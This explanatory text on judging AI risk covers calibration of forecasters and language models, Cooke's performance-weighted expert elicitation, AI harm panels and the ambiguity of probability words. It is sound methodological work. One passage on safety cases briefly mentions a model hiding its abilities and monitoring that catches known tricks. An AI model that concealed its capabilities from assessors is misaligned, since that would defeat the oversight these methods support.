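This correction raises the odds to the power 2.2, so that 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, becomes about 11 to 1, or 92%. It cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. A simpler version, which moved each forecast to another point on the analysts' own scale, did nearly as well but turned every 10% into 0. That is harmless on average across hundreds of political forecasts, but an assessor who changed a 10% chance of catastrophe to 0 would remove the report's most important number. Mandel and Barnes advise other organizations to study their own forecasts before copying the correction.

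### Surveys of staff at AI companies

Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. In its review, METR objected that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 45%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. The answers also could not show afterwards who had judged well. If the model turned out unable to replace a researcher, a forecast of 1% would have a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 45% would have a score of 0.20. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in a percentage.

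Five employees initially gave an answer above the lowest option. Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they meant, and said that they had either been judging a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed anyone hard. But checking only the alarming answers biases the result even if every correction is right. If two people overrate a model by mistake and two others underrate it, following up with only the first two leaves two errors that both make the model look safer. Employees could also tell from the survey's title and wording that its purpose was to help rule a danger level in or out, and the key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see".

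METR also doubted that employees could judge AI's effect on their work at all, because of its own experiment. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen subset of the tasks. They predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, but it raised it by 19%.

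This error would make AI look more capable than it was. It is a reason to think that Anthropic employees' impressions of Opus 4.6 may be far off, but not that they underrated the model.

We also can't correct what programmers report today by simply subtracting 40 points. METR (2026) published results from a second trial with newer tools. Ten programmers from the first trial seemed to finish tasks about 18% faster with AI, with a plausible range from 38% faster to 9% slower. The true gain was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR called the data very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

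For a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how the question was worded. The gain in speed can exceed the gain in value because people can use AI to quickly do things they would otherwise not have bothered to do. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

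METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have learned from the 2025 trial, as Friedman's officials did from two minutes of reading, or they may have overcorrected. METR weakly favors the first explanation. It advises AI companies to define the quantity carefully and to ask managers or productivity researchers, who might judge it better than the workers. It is plausible that they would, but the survey did not test this.

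### Scored forecasts about AI

Forecasts of AI progress give a more direct test because many can now be checked against outcomes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results of a survey in which 421 people made forecasts, including predictions of severity ratings. Most respondents with AI experience were early in their careers, and many expected very rapid progress. The table compares some of the survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

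| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench, human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| OpenAI raises its cyber rating from low to medium | 60% likely | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its autonomy rating from low to medium | 65% likely | Yes |
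| OpenAI raises its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high | 30% likely | Yes |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters predicted most test scores well but were less accurate about consequences. Their three rating forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% on every question, although three questions about one company are far too few to judge them by. According to Epoch AI, many forecasters had not expected models to give novices meaningful help with such weapons. The outcome also depended on how OpenAI chose to label its models, so forecasting a rating meant predicting the company's decisions as well as the model's capabilities. OpenAI's "High" rating in biology in July 2025, for example, was a precaution.

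Other results suggest that progress surprises people in both directions. From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament on long-term risks, and 38 of their questions had resolved by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that subject experts were about as accurate overall as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Both groups underestimated AI's progress on three standard tests, and superforecasters underestimated it more (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*). In a separate study of epidemic risk, most experts did not expect AI to reach one critical threshold until 2030, but models had crossed it by early 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

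The scenario *AI 2027* predicted that AI would score 85% on a test of software repairs by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Cotra, who came third in the survey of 421, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. Assessors therefore cannot correct their AI forecasts by always raising them or always lowering them.

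Feedback may help some forecasters more than others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both greatly underestimated progress at first. By the second year the AI experts had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

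Fewer records of this kind exist for harm. The 2025 survey included questions about tests, ratings, revenue and public concern, but none about how many times an AI agent would break into a real organization's systems, so assessors who rate that danger have much less to learn from.

### What language models say about their own certainty

Models now grade transcripts and review drafts of risk reports, so their stated confidence can affect a rating. In research on model calibration, confidence usually means the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, expressed in numbers or words.

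*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227. Superforecasters typically do better on similar questions, scoring 0.15 to 0.20, and their stated probabilities are off by only about 3 to 5 points on average. The comparison is loose because the people did not answer the same questions. In live tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, people and AI systems do answer the same questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), the best human forecasters there were still ahead of individual AI systems in May 2026, though the systems were steadily improving. Most claims that AI has caught up are based on questions that had already resolved.

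A model's wording can be a poorer guide to whether it is right than its accuracy would suggest. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) examined five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. Phrases that strengthen or weaken a statement tracked correctness perfectly for some models, while for others firmer wording went with more mistakes. The phrasing also depended heavily on the subject and the conversation, so a model's "probably" in a chat may not be comparable to its "probably" in a draft report.

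Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, asked whether models at least express the certainty they have internally. For each step of a model's written reasoning, they scored how decisive the words sounded, from 0 to 1, and compared this with an estimate of the model's internal certainty:

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal certainty|

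Researchers estimated a model's internal certainty from its internal activity, the probabilities it gave to possible next words, and how consistent its continuations were when it repeated a step. The certainty the model expressed in words often differed from these estimates, and prompts that had helped ordinary models mostly failed with reasoning models. But the three estimates disagreed substantially about the same text, so it is hard to say how large the gap between expressed and internal certainty is.

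A perfectly faithful model could still be miscalibrated, because it could be sincerely certain and wrong. One small DeepSeek model in the study solved 63% of a set of olympiad problems and 6% of a set of very hard expert questions, but its decisiveness fell only from 0.83 to 0.68. Newer models may do better. An assessor can check by asking the model for probabilities on questions with known answers, drawn from the same kind of work, and scoring them. Until then, a report should not repeat "almost certainly" from a model's draft unless a person has checked the reasons for it.

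### When the outcome never comes

Scoring works for weather and election forecasts because their outcomes become known. Suppose one assessor puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% and another at 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.9% if the first is right and 90% if the second is, so a decade without one would barely help show which is right. The Brier score doesn't help much with rare events. For an event that occurs once in 1,000 cases, an assessor who always says 0.1% will score about 0.0010 in the long run, and one who says 1%, ten times too high, will score about 0.0011.

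Warnings also change what happens. If a company adds safeguards because an assessor rated a risk as high, the harm may never occur and the assessor will look alarmist. The Good Judgment Project partly addressed this problem with conditional questions, which asked for one probability if a certain event happened first and another if it did not. An assessor could likewise give one estimate for release with a safeguard and another for release without it. Only the estimate that matches what the company does can be scored, but adding the safeguard will not make that estimate look wrong.

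Assessors can also make forecasts about smaller events that do resolve. For the office agent, with invented numbers, they might write down before release:

- In 1,000 runs in new mock offices, the agent will use a stray password at least once: 70%.
- Customers will report more than five unauthorized entries in the first six months: 20%.
- The outside reviewer will find at least one main claim poorly supported: 30%.

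Later tests, incident counts and reviewers' verdicts are all imperfect ways to check a forecast. The company designs the next test and can make it easy. A low incident count may mean only that incidents went undetected, as when Anthropic's first search missed a break-in. A reviewer's verdict is itself a judgment, which the company can influence by choosing the reviewer. Somebody outside the team should therefore choose some of the questions and decide the outcomes. Writing the forecast down first also matters. The quiet first weeks of Opus 4.6's public use reassured METR, but a reviewer who had written down an expected number of incidents beforehand could have said how surprising that was.

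Skill at such questions may transfer only weakly to catastrophes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away but calls extending track records to distant questions an open problem. In the 2025 survey, the same people who predicted most test scores well did worse on risk ratings and revenue in the same year. Respondents who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so a year of scores did little to show which long-term view was better.

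A bad forecasting record is more informative than a good one. If an assessor's 90% claims about next month's tests come true 60% of the time, readers have good reason to distrust the same assessor's 99.9% claim about a catastrophe. If they come true 90% of the time, readers can put more trust in the assessor's figures for the parts of a safety case that resemble those tests, such as how often monitoring catches a known trick. The good record gives readers much less reason to trust the assessor's judgment about whether the model could hide its abilities, because none of the scored forecasts tested that.

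## Combining the judgments of several experts

An assessor who predicts test results well may know little about how customers run their offices, so companies and researchers often ask several experts and then have to combine their answers into one. Suppose five experts put the chance that the office agent exposes a customer's records within a year at 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 20%. The mean is 4.9%, and about four-fifths of it comes from the last expert. The median is 1%, and it would still be 1% if the last expert had said 90%.

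Equal weighting gives every expert the same influence, as the mean does here. It is simple, but it gives an expert who has studied fifty such incidents no more influence than one who is guessing. Performance weighting gives experts influence in proportion to their scores on seed questions, whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon know. If the fifth expert's scores gave her half the total weight and the others shared the rest equally, the panel's figure would be 10.6%. The analyst can also let the experts learn from one another before combining their judgments.

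### Discussion followed by private answers

In a Delphi study, experts revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons, usually without knowing who gave which. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful member to sway the others. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi in which the experts answer privately, talk openly, and then answer privately again. The analyst combines the second answers mathematically. The experts don't have to agree, but they are supposed to use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test each other's reasoning.

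In IDEA, experts also give four numbers for each question: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits. Experts who choose their own limits and then state their confidence in them tend to be less overconfident than those asked for a range at a preset confidence level, such as 90%.

Discussion can remove disagreement that comes only from confusion. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a two-hour IDEA workshop for SaferAI. They asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a language model's help, given the hardest security puzzle the model could solve. Without a model, the chance was 25%. For a model that could solve only the easiest puzzle, six experts first answered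 between 25% and 35%, and one answered 75%. After five minutes of discussion, that expert lowered the 75% estimate to 30%.

But discussion can also make experts copy each other's mistakes, and if they still disagree afterward, the analyst can't tell from the discussion whose judgment is better. Performance weighting is meant to solve the second problem, so an analyst can use both methods.

### Cooke's classical model

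The best-known system of performance weighting is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. Each expert answers both the seed questions and the questions of real interest by giving three numbers. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the highest.

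These numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall into them in the proportions 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05 over many questions. The analyst counts how often it actually did and measures how far the observed shares are from the expected ones:

distance = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

N is the number of seed questions, s is the observed share in an interval, p is the expected share, and the sum runs over the four intervals (an empty interval adds nothing). For a well-calibrated expert, this distance approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that a well-calibrated expert would land at least this far from the expected shares by chance.

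Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions:

| | Truth below the 5% point | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above the 95% point | Distance | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Expert A's 0.83 is the best possible score with ten questions, because the number of hits must be a whole number. The true answer fell outside expert B's range six times, although it should do so only once in ten questions.

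Calibration alone would reward vagueness. An expert who gave enormous ranges and never missed would still score 0.55 if the truth fell equally often on each side of the middle number. The model therefore also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst first sets a background range for each question, by default one that just covers all the experts' numbers and the true value, plus a margin of 10%. For each question, the score is:

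information = Σ p × ln(p / r)

Here r is the fraction of the background range that each of the expert's four intervals covers. Suppose two experts estimate how many of 100 tasks a new model will succeed on, and the background range is 0 to 100. Expert A answers 20, 50 and 80, so the fractions are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and the information score is 0.23. Expert B answers 45, 50 and 55, a range one-sixth as wide, and scores 1.76. The analyst averages each expert's scores over all the seed questions.

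An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score. If the experts' ranges on the other nine questions were similar, the weights would be:

Expert A: 0.83 × 0.23 ≈ 0.19

Expert B: 0.0018 × 1.76 ≈ 0.003

Expert B is almost eight times as informative but gets only 1.7% of the total weight. This is typical of the model because, with five experts and ten seed questions, calibration scores commonly differ by a factor of 10,000, while a factor of two is a notable difference in information. Narrow ranges help an expert only if the truth falls inside them about as often as the expert claimed.

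The model also gives no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off, which the analyst sets where the combined panel would have scored best on the seed questions. In theory, the cut-off also ensures that experts get their highest long-run score by stating what they really believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

The analyst combines the answers by averaging the experts' probability distributions with these weights. Averaging the three numbers instead can give absurd results. Suppose one expert's numbers are 0, 5 and 10 and another's are 90, 95 and 100. Averaging the numbers gives 45, 50 and 55, a narrow range where neither expert expects the true value to be, whereas averaging the distributions gives one hump near 5 and another near 95. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviewed 33 studies.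 In 18 of them, averaging the numbers gave results so overconfident that a standard test rejected their calibration.

### Whether performance weighting works

Experts differ enough in skill that weighting their judgments is worth trying. In those 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts passed the calibration test.

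The first large comparison strongly favored the model. In 2008, Cooke and Louis Goossens published the data from 45 studies and compared performance weighting, equal weighting and relying on the best expert alone. Performance weighting was the best of the three in 27 studies and beat equal weighting in 44. However, *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that Cooke and Goossens measured success with the model's own score, on the same seed questions that had set the weights. Their results therefore don't show how well performance weighting would do on new questions.

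Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008. A real test would compare the two methods on the questions of interest, but the answers to those questions rarely become known. Clemen instead removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and checked how well the panel predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of the 14 studies he examined. If the methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable to performance weighting would occur by chance 21% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that it is better. Lin and Cheng later applied the same test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weighting, but they found no significant difference when they extended the test to 40.

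Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. His example has two experts who predict tosses of a coin. One gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and the panel's forecast is 50%. If the analyst now removes one of the tails, the first expert seems to have done better and gets four times the weight of the second:

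(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68

The panel now gives heads a 68% chance, so it gives only 32% to the tail it has to predict. Removing a head causes the opposite error, so every removal shifts the weights toward whichever expert was wrong about the missing answer. The example exaggerates this bias, because the two experts are exact opposites and each toss has a large effect on the weights. But the bias is real, and it is worst when there are few seed questions.

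To avoid relying on single removals, Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) divided the seed questions in each of 62 studies into a training set and a test set in every possible way. They used the training set to set the weights and the test set to score the panel. Performance weighting scored better in 45 of the 62 studies. Its median was also closer to the truth in 74% of some 75 million predictions, which matters because the model's own score does not include closeness to the truth. The 62 studies were not all independent, though, since the researchers had split some large ones into parts with the same experts.

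Colson and Cooke used Eggstaff's program, with some errors corrected, on 33 newer studies. They put 80% of the seed questions in the training set, and performance weighting won in 26 studies. The chance of that many wins would be about one in 1,000 if the methods were equally good.

| Performance weighting compared with equal weighting, 33 studies | Same questions for weights and test | Separate questions for test |
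|---|---|---|
| Studies in which performance weighting won | 32 | 26 |
| Typical ratio of combined scores | 3.36 | 1.44 |

Most of performance weighting's apparent advantage over equal weighting disappears in a fair test, but a gain of about 44% in the combined score remains. Results vary a lot between studies. Performance weighting scored about 7.5 times as high as equal weighting in one study and less than half as high in another. It tended to do best when the panel had at least one well-calibrated member.

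The 44% gain came from narrower ranges, not from a reduction in error. On separate questions, the performance-weighted panels had twice as much information as the equally weighted ones but were slightly less well calibrated, with calibration scores about 75% as high. Equal weighting was rather well calibrated, even though most individual experts were not. When overconfident experts put their narrow ranges in different places, averaging their distributions produces a wide range that usually contains the truth.

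Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the decision. An engineer choosing the height of a sea wall may gain a lot from a range half as wide, while someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model may prefer a wide range that contains the truth more often. An assessor who reports only the performance-weighted result could make a risk look better understood than it is. Reporting both results would take one extra line and show how much the weighting matters. Colson and Cooke suggest running the separate-questions test within each study and considering equal weights if performance weighting fails it.

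Another weakness is the small number of seed questions. Bolger and Rowe (2015), cited in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), argue that ten are too few to show whether experts are calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Ten questions are better for removing very poor judges than for ranking decent ones. They can expose someone as overconfident as expert B, but an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time has a 38% chance of missing no more than two out of ten, and could even get the top score.

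The p-value is also valid only if the questions are independent. If all ten depend on how fast AI progresses, one surprise can make an expert miss most of them. If the ten questions contain only as much information as five independent ones, expert B's calibration score should be about 0.06 rather than 0.002. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction.

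*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used language models as the experts and found that Cooke's weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though not the best result on every measure. Simple averages did about as well when all the models were strong. The weights helped most when some models were unreliable, especially if they were unreliable only in certain subjects. This fits the evidence from human panels, where much of the benefit comes from identifying which experts to ignore.

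### Expert panels on AI harms

The largest recent panel on AI harms weighted its experts' judgments equally. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a Delphi study by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed every round.

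The experts judged 24 kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks, loss of privacy and AI systems with dangerous capabilities. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five severity levels according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030. Giving 20 points to "catastrophic" meant a 20% chance of catastrophic harm. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and the anonymous reasons given for them.

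In a scenario where organizations and governments took no further measures against AI risks, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. With practical and cost-effective measures, the average for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, but the chance of catastrophe was still at least 5% for every risk.

These numbers are easy to misread because the top severity level is broad. Under MIT FutureTech's published definitions, harm is catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs at least $100 billion, or leads to a global loss of privacy. If a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that any one type reached. So the published average of 21.5% is not the chance that dangerous capabilities will kill more than a million people, and readers can't work out that chance from it.

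The average severity scores can also hide differences in the chance of catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* calculates them by numbering the severity levels from 1 to 5 and weighting each number by its probability. Dangerous capabilities and false information scored almost the same, at 3.49 and 3.44, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and false information a 12.8% chance.

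For each risk, Saeri and colleagues took a plain average of the ratings from between 34 and 163 experts. They describe no seed questions, and they say that their averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and that their panelists are not forecasters with a record of accuracy. The panelists rated only the risks in their own fields, and people who work on a danger may be unusually worried about it.

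Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates than the MIT panel. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but one tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths rather than one million. Because both the definitions and the participants differ, the comparison cannot be used to judge whether the MIT panel was too worried.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament took past performance into account more simply, by reporting the superforecasters' predictions separately from the subject experts'. It did not weight individuals by their answers to seed questions. But selection is itself an extreme form of weighting, as Colson and Cooke note, since choosing superforecasters from the Good Judgment Project gave zero weight to 98% of its participants. The superforecasters were chosen mainly for their performance on questions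 about world politics, and their records gave them no advantage in predicting AI progress, so good performance in one field is not enough to justify a large weight in another.

SaferAI asked its experts for much more detail. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine types of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. For one type, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, they asked human experts how these quantities would change as AI became more capable. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part.

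The nine experts followed the IDEA protocol, with a discussion led by superforecasters between the two rounds. Each expert made 50 estimates, each with upper and lower limits, a confidence level and reasons. To combine the results, the researchers repeatedly picked one expert at random, with equal chances, and ran the whole attack model with that expert's numbers. This weights the experts equally, but it has an advantage over averaging each quantity separately because it keeps each expert's estimates together. If one expert expects many weak attacks and another expects a few devastating ones, the calculation never combines the first expert's number of attacks with the second expert's damage. For the other eight types of attack, the team used language models instead of human experts, an approach that *Scalable Delphi* (2026) also explores.

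SaferAI had no seed questions for scoring the nine experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), its full account of the approach, includes simple calibration exercises to train experts, not to weight their judgments. Murray, Quarks and colleagues instead checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another. This check may reveal experts who are too sure of unusual opinions, but it would also penalize an expert who was rightly sure that everyone else was wrong. The researchers acknowledge that all nine could be far from the truth.

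Some answers suggest that scoring would have been useful. One expert estimated a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, perhaps because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same estimates for every level of AI capability. Both had as much influence as anyone else because all experts were weighted equally. The problem was worse for quantities without an upper limit, where a few very high answers can dominate the mean. In the human experts' results for the total risk, the mean was higher than three-quarters of the distribution.

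| Panel | Experts | Procedure | Weighting | Seed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT FutureTech (Saeri and colleagues) | 272 | Delphi, three rounds | Equal | None described |
| SaferAI pilot (Murray and colleagues) | 7 | IDEA, two rounds | Equal, after excluding two experts who had misread the question | None described |
| SaferAI ransomware model (Murray and colleagues) | 9 | IDEA, two rounds | Equal | Training exercises only |
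| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | 169 | Tournament with discussion | Separate results for experts and superforecasters | None for weighting; some forecasts scored later |

### Good seed questions for AI

In Cooke's model, seed questions have to come from the experts' own field, and the experts must not know the answers when they respond. Trivia about the history of computing would meet the second condition, but it would mainly test memory. A panel on the office agent should face questions that call for the same reasoning as the risk itself. For example, the company could ask for 5%, 50% and 95% points for:

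- the number of runs, out of 1,000 in new mock offices, in which the agent uses a stray password
- the percentage of customers in next month's security audit who turn out to keep passwords in shared folders
- the median number of hours that staff took to respond to the last 50 alerts
- the number of further incidents that a second search of the old test records will find

The questions concern different parts of the path to harm, so an expert who is wrong about the agent may still be right about the customers or the staff. The questions also have numerical answers that will be known within weeks, which matters because a question that takes two years to resolve is of little use for rating a model that will be obsolete by then.

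Seed questions about benchmark scores are the easiest to find, but a panel on AI harms should not rely on them alone. The forecasters who predicted benchmark scores well for 2025 did worse on risk ratings. The answers to ten benchmark questions would also be strongly dependent on one another, because models usually improve on many tests at once.

AI companies have an unusual advantage here because they hold many unpublished results. A company can use these as seed questions and score outside experts the same day. As with scored forecasts, someone outside the company should choose the questions, because the company could pick ones that favor optimistic experts. The company must not score panelists on results they have already seen.

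For misuse, the best source may be uplift studies, which compare how well people do a harmful task, or a safe substitute for it, with and without AI. If experts have to estimate how much AI helps criminals, asking them to predict a study's unpublished results would test a very similar judgment. Few of these studies exist, and they are expensive.

The extra work for the experts would be modest. Ten seed questions require 30 numbers, while SaferAI's ransomware panel gave 200 in a single round, four for each of 50 estimates.

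An expert's good record on seed questions supports only their judgments on similar questions, so it makes sense to weight experts separately for each part of a risk model and to use equal weights for the parts that no seed question resembles.

### When an average hides two camps

For the hardest puzzle in SaferAI's pilot, five experts gave final estimates of 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. The mean is 58%, but nobody's estimate was within 11 points of it.

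The experts had worked in two separate groups, with the two low estimates coming from one and the three high ones from the other. The high group argued that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The low group replied that the puzzles are neat, isolated problems, whereas creating real malware means handling many messy problems at once. Both groups knew how hard the puzzles were but disagreed about what a model's success on them implies about real attacks.

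The five estimates may also represent fewer than five independent opinions. One expert in the low group said the discussion had persuaded them to focus less on the task's difficulty and more on whether it resembled a real network. If others were persuaded in the same way, the panel holds closer to two independent opinions than five. An organizer could check by mixing the groups after the second round and asking for a third estimate.

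The average from a large panel can hide the same kind of split. The MIT panel's average of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities could mean that nearly everyone put the chance near 20%, or that a quarter of the experts said 80% and the rest said 2%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are. The published interval of 16.9% to 26.4% describes how precisely the study measured the average, not how much the experts disagreed. With ten times as many experts, the interval would shrink to about a third of its width even if they disagreed just as much.

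A decision maker who trusts all the experts equally and must act at once can use the average. If the decision can wait, the split matters, because evidence that settled a dispute between 2% and 80% would change the estimate a lot. The report should therefore show the individual answers and each side's main reason, as it should for severity ratings.

Performance weighting does not reliably solve this problem and can conceal it. In 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, including one with a 21-member panel, the best-scoring combination was identical to the best expert's answers, so everyone else's answers had no effect on the result. If such a panel were split over an AI risk, one person's luck on ten seed questions could decide which camp the published number came from. The seed questions may also fail to show which camp has better judgment, just as the scored forecasts for 2025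 did little to show whose long-term view of AI was better.

When experts disagree, it is usually better to look for evidence on the point that divides them. In SaferAI's pilot, two groups of experts disagreed about how much success at puzzles reveals about real attacks. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of the same kind would not help, because the groups would still interpret the results differently. They instead recommend uplift studies, which could directly measure how much a model helps people with a realistic task.

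## How readers misread probability words

A panel of experts may produce a number, but the published rating is usually a word, and readers have to guess what number it stands for. Even the people who chose the word may disagree about what it means. In March 1951 American intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

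Kent then asked the other board members, whose answers ranged from 20% to 80%. This worried him even more, since they had all worked on the text and agreed to the same sentence. It was the office's 29th estimate, and he wondered whether the board had only seemed to agree for the past five months. People can easily agree on a vague phrase because each of them can have a different figure in mind. Staff at an AI company who settle on "low" after a long argument may also mean different things by it.

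Kent thought "possibility" was much of the problem. Some people call anything "possible" that isn't ruled out, while others use the word for a fairly low chance, somewhere below 40%. Adding "serious" or "distinct" raises the implied chance by an amount nobody can state. Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" only for events whose odds they could not estimate, and never with an adjective in front of it. He called it fudging to use phrases such as "may well", which imply odds that the evidence cannot support, but some of his colleagues, whom he called the poets, preferred them.

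### The spread of meanings

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) pooled 20 studies in which students, physicians, science writers and others put numbers on 52 expressions. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between studies. "Always" averaged 98%, "certain" 95%, and "impossible" and "never" 1%. The main exception was "possible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) gives its average as about 37%, but the answers cluster near zero and near 50%, so the average describes neither group.

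Readers of a report can disagree widely about what a probability word means even when the average interpretation is stable. Wark's early survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other terms. In a much larger and more recent online quiz, reported in Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, over 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. The table shows some of the results, as calculated by Thimons (2026) in *Tidy Tuesday*. The third column gives the range of answers after leaving out the lowest and highest tenth, and the last column divides the top of that range by the bottom.

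| Phrase | Median | Middle 80% of answers | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–10% | 10 |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 1–20% | 20 |
| Improbable | 10% | 1–30% | 30 |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% | 6 |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% | 4 |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% | 3.2 |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% | 1.4 |
| Highly likely | 90% | 75–95% | 1.3 |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% | 1.1 |

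"Realistic possibility" has the widest range in percentage points, from 25% to 80%. It officially means 40 to 50% in Britain, but at least half of the respondents put it at 60% or more. Kent found a very close range for "serious possibility" among the members of his board 75 years earlier.

AI risk ratings mostly use words for low probabilities. Readers' interpretations of these words are close together in percentage points but far apart as ratios, and ratios are what matter for expected harm. Suppose an accident would kill 1,000 people. If it is described as "likely", readers at the two ends of the middle 80% would expect 600 and 850 deaths. If it is described as "highly unlikely", they would expect 10 and 200. Thimons concludes that words for the extremes, such as "almost certain", are remarkably stable, but when interpretations are compared as ratios, this is true only at the top of the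 scale.

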